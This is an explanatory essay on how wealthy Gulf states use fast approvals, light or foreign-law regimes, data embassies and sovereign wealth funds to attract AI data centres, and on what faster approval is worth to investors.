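# How wealthy states use permissive rules to attract AI data centres, and the limits of that strategy

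## What is regulatory arbitrage, and why does it matter where AI data centres are built?

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of placing or structuring an activity so that lighter rules apply to it. Banks do it when they swap one asset for another that requires them to hold less capital, and companies do it when they register in Bermuda to pay less tax. In the 2020s some rich states, above all the Gulf monarchies, began to attract AI companies partly by making this kind of arbitrage possible. They offer capital, electricity, quick approval and laws that are light or friendly to foreigners. In return they get large data centres, advanced chips and, they hope, political influence. The leading example is the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where the Abu Dhabi company G42 is building a campus that OpenAI plans to use.

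### Choosing rules and selling them

Lawyers took the term "regulatory arbitrage" from finance. *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* (Murray, 2026) traces it to arguments about offshore banking in the era of deregulation, and finds little agreement today on what it covers. Two definitions by American law professors are often cited. Frank Partnoy's, from 1997, covers transactions designed to cut costs or make profits by using differences between laws. Victor Fleischer's, from 2010, focuses on how parties structure a deal to exploit a gap between its economic substance and its legal treatment. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) quotes both and repeats Fleischer's example of a company that incorporates in Bermuda rather than Delaware to save tax. The company's business is the same in either place, but it would run better under Delaware's corporate law, because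 that law does more to keep managers working for shareholders.

In ordinary arbitrage, traders buy where a thing is cheap and sell where it is expensive until the two prices meet. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that regulatory arbitrage does not close the gap in this way. Suppose a bank holds a share worth $100, and a rule requires it to set aside capital at a cost of 1%, so the position costs the bank $101. A derivative with the same payoff carries a charge of only 0.5%, so it costs $100.50. However many banks switch to the derivative, the 50-cent difference remains until somebody changes the rule, which takes politics. This is partly encouraging for a state that hopes to profit from a difference in rules, because its customers cannot compete the advantage away, but another government can still remove it by changing its own law.

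Both definitions describe the customer, but a government may have written the lighter rule to attract that customer. Palan (2002) names this practice in the title of *Tax Havens and the Commercialization of State Sovereignty*. Palan argues that markets had become integrated across borders while each state's law still applied only within its borders, and that lawyers and officials began the trade in law while trying to reconcile the two. Dainoff, in *Outlaw Heaven*, treats becoming a tax haven as a deliberate development strategy, in which places with few people and little natural wealth pass laws that create a "virtual resource", banking secrecy, and live on the proceeds.

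Regulatory arbitrage can mean a company choosing lighter rules or a state offering them in the hope of gain. Either can happen without the other. Pollman recounts that Amazon avoided sales tax for its first fifteen years and had a price advantage of 8–10% over local shops. No American state had set out to give it that advantage. A state can also offer very light rules and attract no companies.

Merchant shipping is the clearest case of a state selling access to its law. Every merchant ship sails under a state's flag, and that state's law governs safety and labour on board. States with open registries let foreign owners use their flag for a fee. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) reports that at the start of 2026, ships under Liberia's flag had a carrying capacity of 447 million tons, compared with 350 million for Panama and 318 million for the Marshall Islands, out of a world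 total of 2.5 billion. The largest owners were in Greece, China and Japan. Greek owners control the most tonnage, but ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* counts only 789 ships under the Greek flag and about 5,400 under Liberia's.

Liberia needs very little to register ships, because registration is paperwork and the ships never have to visit Monrovia. An owner who dislikes the terms can switch to another country's flag. Some technology companies have changed jurisdictions just as easily. In 2018, shortly before the European Union's new privacy law took effect, Facebook rewrote its terms and conditions to put the data of 1.5 billion users beyond the law's reach.

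A company that builds a data centre in Abu Dhabi to get permits quickly also takes on the local climate, courts, power grid and neighbours. Pollman calls this bundling, and argues that the more tightly a law is tied to other things a company needs or dislikes, the less room there is for arbitrage. Annelise Riles, a legal scholar whom Pollman quotes, would limit the term "regulatory arbitrage" to cases where all the relevant differences are in "law or regulatory practice". By that test the Gulf's offer is only partly regulatory arbitrage, since money, land and electricity differ too. But regulatory practice includes how fast officials act, and speed is a large part of the Gulf's appeal. The term is still useful here in its looser sense, as long as we ask how much of the attraction comes from the rules and how much from the other things bundled with them.

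### What an AI data centre contains

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers for training and running AI models. Its basic unit is the rack, a metal cabinet a little over two metres tall. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculation. It draws over 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes and about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips and release the heat outdoors through rows of chillers. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, costs $32 billion, occupies a plot larger than 450 football pitches and needs about as much electricity as the population of Seattle.

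Most of that money goes into computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear power plant). Hardware accounts for $30 billion of this, and the other $14 billion covers land, the building, cooling, electrical equipment and labour. *The Compute Coalition*, by Carnegie Endowment researchers Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), cites a higher Bank of America estimate for hardware, about 80% of capital spending. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that a one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run.

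Chips also lose their value sooner than buildings do. The cost model behind the May estimate spreads each purchase over its useful life, and Epoch AI calculates that each dollar spent on servers costs the owner 24 cents a year, compared with 13 cents for each dollar spent on the building. The whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year. Electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of that, given the model's assumptions about American power prices and how heavily the servers are used. Free electricity would therefore cut a tenant's yearly costs by about 7%. Servers are the largest cost, and as the Carnegie researchers point out, their price is much the same worldwide, so a host can make them cheaper for a tenant only by paying for some of them.

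Companies use these machines for training and inference. Training produces a model by having a system process an enormous body of text and other data and adjust itself to the patterns there. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that a recent training run for a frontier system, one among the most capable of its time, took around 10²⁶ calculations, while a single answer takes about 10¹⁴. One training run thus takes as much calculation as a trillion answers. It also occupies hundreds of thousands of chips on one task, so developers have mostly wanted them on one site, though Ostrovsky expects that they could link several sites by fibre-optic cable if no single site can supply the power.

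Training has no users waiting for a reply, so it can go wherever there is enough electricity. People disagree more about where inference should go. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* describes operators building for inference in and near cities to reach users quickly, and forecasts that inference will make up more than half of all AI compute (processing capacity) by 2030. Epoch AI thinks distance matters little, because a signal from Texas reaches Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, while a model needs something like ten seconds to write a thousand words. Both can be right about different products, since a self-driving car needs an immediate response but a program that spends an hour writing software does not. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, counts the Gulf's position between Europe, Asia and Africa among its advantages because it shortens these delays. If Epoch AI is right,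 that advantage matters little for most present uses, but the Gulf can also serve distant users, as a campus of several gigawatts there will have to do because the local population is small.

A lack of electricity rules out far more places than distance does. Epoch AI compared national power generation with 30 gigawatts, the upper end of what it expected American AI data centres to need by late 2027. That is about 5% of generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. Even one 3.3-gigawatt campus, the size Microsoft plans for its largest, would take 9% of British generation. Far fewer states could host AI on this scale than could write a permissive law.

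### The parties, and what wealth adds

The host state is where the data centre stands. The home state is where the companies involved have their headquarters, nearly always the United States, and it has a say because companies need a government permit, called an export licence, to send advanced chips abroad. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department cleared G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each (Soliman 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*).

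The AI developer makes the model, the cloud operator owns or runs the machines, and the chip designer supplies the processors. OpenAI and Anthropic, both developers, mostly rent machines from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The roles overlap. Google develops models, rents out machines and owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and in spring 2026 the developer xAI agreed to rent an entire data centre in Tennessee to its rival Anthropic. Chip design is even more concentrated. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of all AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, whoever designed it.

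The last party is the sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, which is what most distinguishes a rich host from a poor one. Liberia can draft a permissive law as easily as Abu Dhabi can, but it cannot put up $38 billion for a one-gigawatt site, a sum several times its annual economic output. A Gulf state can pay for the land, substations and power plants, and share the cost of the chips. It can also buy stakes in its tenants. The Qatar Investment Authority and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 and the state fund Mubadala launched in 2024, have both invested in xAI, as Soliman notes. A fund that owns part of a developer has access to its management that no licensing office has, and it profits if the developer does well anywhere in the world.

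Carnegie researchers estimate that America's largest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on AI clusters in 2026, and the companies can raise most of that without help from the Gulf. A host state's wealth may matter as much indirectly. Dainoff observes that even tax havens, which need little capital, tend to be stable, well governed and fairly rich, because foreign banks and lawyers want a reliable partner. A company placing tens of billions of dollars of chips abroad has more reason than a bank to want one.

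### Where the compute is now

Most of the world's AI compute is currently in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters there as of May 2025, with 14% in China and less than 5% in the European Union. A newer estimate, published in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026 and based on customs records instead of lists of known clusters, is similar: since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries combined, including the Gulf states. Ownership is about as concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so a data centre in the Gulf may still belong to one of these five companies.

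The Carnegie researchers think location still matters. A government with the machines on its territory can tax them, inspect them, insist on local partners and decide where data may go. It can also deal more firmly with a company that has sunk capital in the country than with one that serves it from another continent. But the researchers also say that the host does not automatically control the models that companies train there, that the hardware comes from abroad, and that a model soon falls behind without regular updates from its developer.

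Their boldest claim is that, like the oil exporters' cartel OPEC, a host with even a single-digit percentage of world compute would have power over others if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. Such a threat is hard to make credible, because a host that switched off a foreign tenant would have trouble finding the next one and would need new chips within three to six years from the same few foreign suppliers. Unlike oil exporters, who own what they withhold, a state that hosts data centres mostly has other people's computers on its land, which it attracted by offering good terms. When do permissive rules give a rich state leverage over the companies and governments on the other side of that bargain?

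## What do wealthy host states offer AI companies?

Permissive rules give a state leverage only if a company values them and cannot easily get them elsewhere. Gulf governments rarely offer such rules without also offering money. In September 2026 Abdullah Alswaha, Saudi Arabia's communications minister, went to Silicon Valley to court leading AI companies. The kingdom plans to develop more than 14 gigawatts of capacity for them, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026).

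Much of this is still only planned. *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (Hajjaji, 2025) put the Saudi target at 2 gigawatts by 2030, to be built through Humain. The whole Gulf had about 1 gigawatt installed or under construction at the end of 2024, mostly for ordinary cloud computing, according to an industry count cited in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026).

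### Quick approval

Gulf rulers can get data centres built quickly because few other people have to agree. Alexander, a fellow at Rice University's Baker Institute, attributes this to centralised monarchies that depend on oil revenue and have often had to raise output or cut spending sharply at short notice. The rulers' interest in a project seems to matter more than any published exemption. Bahrain's government told its agencies in 2017 to prioritise cloud services, and two years later Amazon opened the region's first very large cloud data centre there. Kuwait has resources similar to its neighbours' but had no national AI strategy until 2024, and it lags well behind them.

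Abu Dhabi's five-gigawatt campus is the largest example. The US and UAE governments announced it during President Trump's visit in May 2025. Alexander describes a ten-square-mile site, apparently in an industrial zone, with separately owned data centres led by G42 and American partners. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* schedules the first 500 megawatts for 2026, less than twenty months after the announcement.

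Neighbours who oppose a data centre in some of these states have few ways to stop it. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes a country without political parties, a free press, open elections or freedom of assembly. Residents of a democracy usually rely on these to fight planning decisions. Investors may see their absence as an advantage, even though governments would not promote it as one.

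Gulf states compete for data centres with fast-track licensing, but operators still face formal requirements. Hajjaji, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, notes that telecommunications regulators often supervise the sites. In Saudi Arabia, an operator must register with the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, and may have to submit to cybersecurity audits, disclose its power use and meet minimum standards of physical security. Failing to obtain a required licence can delay the opening. Foreigners from outside the Gulf cannot own land in some areas, so most developers hold a long-term right to use it, such as a *musataha*, which lets them build on someone else's land. They must register that right properly for lenders to accept it as security.

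Operators also have to negotiate for electricity. *The Gulf Data Centre Opportunity and Legal Landscape in the GCC* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, warns that clean energy is in short supply and that tariffs can include variable surcharges. It advises operators to fix the price in a long-term agreement.

The discretion that speeds up approvals can also harm companies. Alexander concedes that dependence on a few royals and officials sometimes sends money into unproductive projects or leads to sudden reversals of policy. If a ruler loses interest in a project, a company that got its permit in weeks because the ruler favoured it has less protection than one that spent years satisfying a statute.

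### Few laws written for AI

Saudi Arabia has no general AI law and has announced no formal process for making one, according to the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. The kingdom's data and AI authority, SDAIA, publishes guidance on generative AI, deepfakes, ethics and adoption, but this guidance doesn't bind private companies unless another law makes it enforceable. The UAE and Qatar take a similar approach, which Crowell & Moring's *The Middle East's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence and Data Security* (2025) calls "soft law". For the UAE, it lists a set of ethics principles from December 2022 and a charter of twelve principles from June 2024.

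Qatar's financial rules are an exception to this permissive approach. In April 2024, its central bank issued mandatory rules that require financial companies to get its approval before they use any high-risk AI system. This requirement would apply to a bank that buys such a system, but not to a developer that only trains models in Qatar.

A company also cannot count on permissive rules lasting as long as its data centre. Between March and July 2026, Saudi regulators issued several new documents, including a Responsible AI Policy and a framework for managing AI risk. In *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), the consultancy DGA Group notes that some of these are non-binding but expects binding rules to follow in time. It describes the government as wanting both to speed up the use of AI and to control it.

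The description of the Gulf as lightly regulated is least accurate for data protection. Qatar passed a privacy law in 2016, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE did so in 2021. Crowell & Moring find that all three laws largely follow the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The main difference for companies is that they are less certain what the Gulf laws allow. Saudi law now lets a business process non-sensitive personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest", as European law does, but businesses there lack the detailed guidance that European businesses have on what qualifies.

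The UAE's free zones exempt companies from limits on foreign ownership, but their data rules are, if anything, stricter than the mainland's. A company set up in the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) or the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) can be wholly foreign-owned, while the law may restrict foreign ownership in some sectors elsewhere in the country. Each zone has its own privacy regime, and Crowell & Moring report that the zones' regulators usually enforce their rules more stringently than the mainland does, because their international credibility depends on it. In 2023 the DIFC added the Middle East's first regulation on autonomous AI systems. Foreign companies choose these zones because they recognise the rules, which may matter more to them than having fewer rules.

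Host states can also offer tax concessions. Hajjaji reports that Saudi Arabia gives a 30-year exemption from corporate tax to companies that base their regional headquarters in the kingdom. Companies are also under pressure to accept, since the cabinet decision that Hajjaji cites for the exemption governs government agencies' contracts with companies that have no such headquarters. The UAE has levied a federal corporate tax of 9% since 2023. It has no comprehensive tax treaty with the United States, so American investors cannot rely on a treaty for relief from double taxation.

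### Foreign law on Saudi soil

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's Communications, Space and Technology Commission published a draft Global AI Hub Law for a month's consultation. The draft would let foreign governments and companies keep data and run services in Saudi Arabia under another country's law. It does not regulate AI, despite its name. A "hub" is either a whole data centre or a physically separate and clearly marked part of one. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) and Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) describe three classes of hub.

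| Class of hub | Who uses it | Whose law governs | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its sole use | The guest country's | A treaty between Saudi Arabia and the guest country |
| Extended | A private operator, for itself or its subscribers | The guest country's, for the operator's services | The treaty, plus an agreement with the operator |
| Virtual | Customers of a service provider based in Saudi Arabia | For customers' content, that of an approved foreign state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated | Saudi approval; no treaty |

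A private hub is a full data embassy, and the treaty would give its staff, premises and equipment immunities like those of a diplomatic mission. An American AI developer would use an extended or virtual hub instead. For an extended hub, the United States would have to sign a treaty with Saudi Arabia and guarantee that the operator obeys the relevant laws. A virtual hub would be easier to arrange, because Saudi Arabia could approve the United States as a "designated foreign state" without a treaty, but it would cover less. Foreign law would apply to "customer content", which *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* explains as the software, data, text and images that customers store or process there. That definition seems wide enough to include a trained model. The building, the power supply and the provider's staff would presumably remain under Saudi law.

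This is an unusual form of regulatory arbitrage, because the tenant still has to follow all its home rules. A German company in a virtual hub would still have to obey the GDPR, and a Pinsent Masons lawyer expects European customers to welcome that. The tenant avoids a second set of rules and the risk that a Saudi court will order it to do something its home law forbids.

The draft would let the Saudi state intervene in several ways. Local authorities could enter a private hub in an emergency. They could act against content in a virtual hub if they reasonably considered that hosting it might harm the kingdom or interfere in another state's affairs. The Council of Ministers could end any arrangement to protect safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest country ceased. Customers of a virtual hub would then have at least 120 days to leave, while the treaty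 would set the period for the other two classes. Four months is long enough to copy data to another provider, but a developer with a hall full of its own racks would have a much harder time because it would also have to find a site with spare power for them.

As of August 2026, Saudi Arabia does not appear to have adopted the law. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) described it in January as not yet enacted, and CMS gives the same status. *Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026) still called it a draft at the end of August, more than fifteen months after the consultation closed. The delay has not obviously harmed the kingdom. Some analysts saw embassy status as a way for Saudi Arabia to obtain American chips that export controls would otherwise have kept out, but Computer Weekly reported in May 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to ship 18,000 of its advanced chips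 to a Saudi state-owned buyer. The chips depended on a decision in Washington, which Saudi Arabia secured while the law was still a draft.

### Data embassies and common-law courts in the UAE

The idea of a data embassy comes from Estonia, which wanted to protect its own records after a wave of cyberattacks in 2007 knocked out banks, newspapers and government websites. In 2017 it signed an agreement to keep copies of critical data in Luxembourg under Estonian law, and Monaco made a similar arrangement in 2021. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 inviting other countries to store data on its territory. Nighat calls Bahrain and Saudi Arabia "sovereignty-sellers" because, unlike Estonia, they hope to earn money and influence by hosting other people's data.

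The UAE's version comes from a company, G42, which announced a "Digital Embassies" framework in January 2026. The UAE and a partner government would first agree whose law governs the data. G42's subsidiary Core42 would then enforce the agreement with a system called Greenshield, which controls who has access, how the data may move and what auditors can see. G42 reported talks with partner countries but named none that had signed. India is the best-documented prospect. After the two countries met in early 2026, the Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) said only that they were "exploring" a data embassy. The Times of Oman's *India, UAE to explore possibility of establishing 'Digital Embassies'* quoted India's foreign secretary as saying that they might first have to work out a regulatory framework. Nighat found that India was still exploring the idea in August.

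The Saudi and Emirati schemes thus suit different customers. The Saudi draft would create standing categories that a private company could use, while G42 mainly wants governments as tenants. According to Semafor, G42 pitches its scheme to them as protection against disasters and cybercrime, and as a cheaper option for countries where land and energy are expensive. An AI developer would gain indirectly from the Emirati scheme if foreign governments ran the developer's models on their own data in Abu Dhabi.

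Nighat doubts that either scheme can deliver what it promises its guests. A data embassy is only as reliable as the treaty, the host's stability and the companies that run the machines, and in the Gulf those companies use American chips and software. Even Estonia relied on Microsoft and other private suppliers. The objection matters most to a government that wants independence from American technology, and hardly at all to an American developer, which is already subject to American law and supplies much of the technology itself.

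Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, ADGM, is a more tangible offer than any data embassy because its courts have been working for years. They apply English common law and operate separately from the mainland's courts. According to Hajjaji, investors often place the holding company that owns a data centre in ADGM or the DIFC, and name one of them as the seat of arbitration, because the zones' courts offer relatively autonomous enforcement. Abu Dhabi set up ADGM's courts and chose to adopt the English law they apply, whereas a foreign court would have jurisdiction in a hub.

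Whether the zone's law applies also depends more on the contract than on where the servers are. Two investors can take a dispute over a lease or a share sale to an ADGM court even though the servers are in an industrial zone on the other side of the emirate. BCLP add that a company may still need a mainland licence to work for government or regulated industries. The free zones replace the UAE's civil and commercial law, but federal criminal law still applies inside them.

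### Where "permissive" is the wrong word

Companies that want Gulf customers face stricter rules than those that only want Gulf electricity. Hajjaji warns that health, financial and government data may have to stay in the country where they originate. BCLP report that Saudi government bodies must generally host their data within the kingdom and cannot build their own infrastructure, so they often use approved cloud providers. Law firms differ on the Saudi rules for personal data. Crowell & Moring say it must be stored in Saudi Arabia and can be transferred abroad only under specific conditions and with approval. BCLP, writing ten months later, say it can be transferred to any country with equivalent protection, or under approved safeguards. A company would want legal advice before relying on BCLP's more permissive reading.

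Data localisation rules make it harder for the Gulf to become a hub. If each state keeps its own sensitive data at home, a campus in Abu Dhabi cannot simply serve Saudi ministries, and an operator may have to run separate facilities for each country. But localisation also brings in tenants, because a cloud company that wants Saudi government contracts has to put machines in Saudi Arabia, whether or not it likes the permit rules. BCLP list localisation among the main reasons for the region's growth.

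Local partners also bring obligations. Where a sovereign fund such as Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) joins a project, Hajjaji notes that the state may want a joint venture under local law and the right to approve key operating decisions. The foreign partner must then consider whether it could enforce an award against a state body, and may want the contract to include a waiver of sovereign immunity. Saudi and Emirati labour rules require companies to employ citizens, including in a growing number of technical and managerial jobs. Under a large Saudi contract for AI or cloud services, the supplier can also be required to reinvest part of the contract's value in the kingdom. A company that misses its targets risks fines, exclusion from public contracts and, in some cases, suspension of its licence.

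In the UAE, online speech that causes "damage to national unity" can carry life imprisonment or death, according to The Intercept. The Intercept also mentions ToTok, a messaging app that press reports and outside researchers linked to the Emirati government and G42. A former G42 engineer told WIRED that AI had analysed all of the app's messages and calls for content the government considered suspicious. A company that offers a chatbot to Emirati residents has to consider how it may answer questions about the ruling family, and what information the authorities may request about the users who ask them.

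Most of these burdens fall on services for local users. A training run that uses a developer's own data involves no Emirati users or Saudi patient records, and it needs few employees once the building is finished. The Gulf may therefore be quite permissive for a developer training models there, while a cloud provider that serves ministries and banks from the same building works under some of the industry's more demanding rules.

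### What the funds own

Alexander cites an estimate that Gulf sovereign wealth funds manage over $5 trillion. The six Gulf monarchies sent $313 billion of capital abroad in 2024, equal to 13% of their economic output. Three of them have set up state companies for AI. Abu Dhabi has MGX, which is aiming for a portfolio of $100 billion. Saudi Arabia's PIF launched Humain in May 2025, and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) launched Qai that December. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both G42, which leads the Abu Dhabi campus, and MGX, which invests in companies that might rent space there.

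MGX owns part of three of the leading American developers. Besides xAI, in which the QIA also invested, it has backed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX joined other investors in Anthropic's funding rounds of $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May, according to The Intercept. The UAE government treats these holdings as part of its diplomacy, and an article from its Washington embassy, *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships*, lists Anthropic and xAI among its investments.

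How much influence this buys is hard to tell, because The Intercept could not report the size of MGX's stake in Anthropic or any voting rights. Anthropic declined to comment, and MGX did not respond. The May round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and its investors bought less than 7% of the company between them. MGX's share was presumably much smaller, and The Intercept also infers from the fund's late arrival that its stake and influence are limited. A stake of that size would not let Abu Dhabi decide where Anthropic builds.

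Much of the money for data centres has also gone abroad. MGX was a founding partner of Stargate, the venture that builds data centres for OpenAI in the United States, and has promised tens of billions of dollars for American sites. In October 2025 MGX and the Kuwait Investment Authority joined a group that bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, at a valuation of $40 billion. Aligned has 5 gigawatts of capacity, as much as Abu Dhabi plans for its whole campus at home. The UAE also agreed with France in February 2025 to finance a one-gigawatt campus there, with an announced investment of €30–50 billion.

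So far, poorer countries have received only promises. The UAE has signed memoranda with ten governments, including those of Egypt, Kenya, India and Uzbekistan, that could lead to as much as 8 gigawatts of data centres, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE could invest billions of dollars in overseas data centres*. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, filling all that capacity with AI hardware would cost about $300 billion, three times the portfolio MGX is aiming for. Most of the projects will probably be smaller, less specialised or paid for by someone else.

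### Anthropic's argument over Gulf money

Anthropic previously refused Saudi investment on national security grounds, according to an earlier CNBC report cited by The American Bazaar. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also publicly argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. In July 2025, however, WIRED obtained a message in which Amodei told staff that the company would now seek investment from the UAE and Qatar.

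In a memo quoted in WIRED's report *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, estimates the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and argues that access to it would greatly benefit a company trying to stay at the frontier. He concedes that the investment would enrich dictators, but writes that a company would find it "pretty difficult" to operate if its success could never benefit anyone bad.

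Amodei worried that a fund that might join the next funding round would have "soft power" over Anthropic even if it never made a formal demand. He also worried that rivals were in a race to the bottom, each gaining by forming closer ties with the Gulf than the last. He proposed taking only "narrowly scoped", "purely financial" investment and refusing if investors asked for more (quoted in Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*). Anthropic had opposed large training clusters in the Middle East, and Amodei meant to take the money without giving up that position.

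Critics found the distinction too convenient. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that Anthropic's part-ownership by Abu Dhabi makes its warnings about authoritarian AI look like "a cynical policy position". The charge of hypocrisy has some force, but whether the safeguard works depends on whether Anthropic can refuse a request from an investor it hopes will invest again. Refusing is easier for a company with plenty of other investors.

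### How scarce is the money?

By that measure, Anthropic's position improved quickly. Within a year of the memo it had raised $95 billion in two rounds, nearly the minimum Amodei thought the entire Middle East could supply. MGX invested in both rounds, but if its share was as small as The Intercept supposes, Anthropic could have raised that amount elsewhere.

The Gulf is also a small source of capital compared with the others. If the Gulf monarchies had put all of their 2024 capital outflow into AI, they would have covered less than half of what America's largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026. Lenders are adding more. Alexander reports that JP Morgan expects companies to issue $1.5 trillion of bonds for AI over five years, and Morgan Stanley projects $800 billion of private credit.

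Alexander nonetheless thinks Gulf capital matters, because even the largest companies are struggling to finance their plans. By November 2025 OpenAI had made commitments of $1.4 trillion for data centres. In February 2026 SpaceX bought Elon Musk's xAI for $250 billion, a deal that many observers attributed to xAI's need for SpaceX's cash. Cases like these suggest that Gulf money is most useful to developers with large losses. Unlike companies with profitable cloud businesses, they cannot pay from earnings or borrow against them, so they need investors who will buy shares, invest very large sums and wait years for a return. A sovereign fund can do that more readily than most investors.

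Even so, a developer does not have to build in the Gulf to get the money. MGX helps pay for data centres in the United States, and it acquired its stake in Anthropic through a fundraising effort that Amodei wanted to keep free of other commitments. The UAE has also pledged $1.4 trillion to its partnership with the United States, so much of its capital will be available to companies that build only there. The fund's money can bring a tenant to Abu Dhabi only if the fund makes using the campus a condition of the investment or pays for part of the campus.

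## How much is faster approval worth to a data centre investor?

A developer can take Gulf money and still build in Texas, so a Gulf campus has to offer something a Texan one does not. The advantage usually cited is speed. Using a financial model published in June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that opening a year earlier is worth more to an investor than cheap electricity or a tax break. But they estimated that the UAE's lead over the United States was only two months, and permits explain little of it.

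### What a delay costs

The model compares a new 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The site uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and a large technology company pays for it out of its own earnings. For each country, the researchers estimated the cost of equipment, construction, electricity, staff and tax, and how long it would take to get the first chips running. They added up the cash the site would generate over twelve years, plus eight times its average yearly earnings for the value of the business after that. Because money that arrives later is worth less, they discounted future amounts by about 6% a year after inflation. They call the total the site's life-cycle value, and for an American site it is about $10 billion.

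| Change to the American site | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | $877 million |
| Delay of one year | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Delay of six months | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Delay of three months | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, partly passed on to buyers | $172 million |

A year's delay costs the owner about $550 million, although the site earns nearly $200 million a month, or over $2 billion a year, when it first reaches full capacity. The loss is smaller than a year's revenue because the owner still gets that revenue, a year late, and also spends most of the money a year late. Nearly all of the loss comes from the discount rate, since pushing $10 billion back by a year at 6% costs about $570 million. At 10%, a year's delay would take about 9% off a site's value, so speed is worth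 most to companies that pay a lot for capital, including the loss-making developers that have the most use for Gulf money.

A late site may never recover the income it missed, however. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) assumes that it doesn't. The paper compares ways of powering an AI data centre across the continental United States, and adds to the cost of each the computing that the owner misses during construction, valued at a market rent of $2.40 per chip-hour. For a site with 100,000 chips, which needs about 131 megawatts, that comes to $2.1 billion a year. A grid connection is generally the cheapest option without this added cost, but including it makes an off-grid solar farm with batteries, which takes about two years to build, the cheapest in 85% of locations. Power from such a farm is expensive, at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour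 even in West Texas.

This charge is probably too high for most projects, because chips usually arrive at the end of construction and a company can often use them elsewhere if a building is late. The Carnegie figure may be too low for a developer that loses customers to a rival while it waits. In both analyses, which used different methods and data, a site's opening date matters more than its electricity price.

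### What two months are worth

The Carnegie researchers estimated that time to power, which runs from a project's approval to its first working chips, is 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States. Most of the other countries take between two and three years, but South Korea takes 40 months and Germany 42. The ranking by life-cycle value follows these times closely. The UAE comes first, followed by the United States, Finland, Canada and India, and Germany comes last. These results assume peacetime. In the researchers' war scenarios, the UAE falls behind the United States.

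The UAE's two-month lead is worth about $90 million or about $119 million, depending on which of the model's estimates one uses. The lower value assumes that a year's delay costs $543 million, or about $45 million a month. The higher value assumes that a three-month delay costs $178 million, or about $59 million a month.

The estimates differ because the model discounts cash by the year. A long delay pushes the chip purchase into the following year, so the model treats billions of dollars of spending as happening a full twelve months later, which makes the loss look smaller. A three-month delay is apparently too short to have the same effect. This problem, which the researchers acknowledge, also explains why a year's delay costs much less than two six-month delays.

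On either figure, Abu Dhabi's two-month lead in approval is worth about 1% of the site's value. The tax incentives that American states typically give are worth three or four times as much.

In the model, the UAE's whole advantage over the United States is 3.5%, or about $350 million, so speed accounts for between a quarter and a third of it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues do not break down the rest. Lower taxes and cheaper construction probably explain some of it, though an American company may still owe US tax on what it earns abroad.

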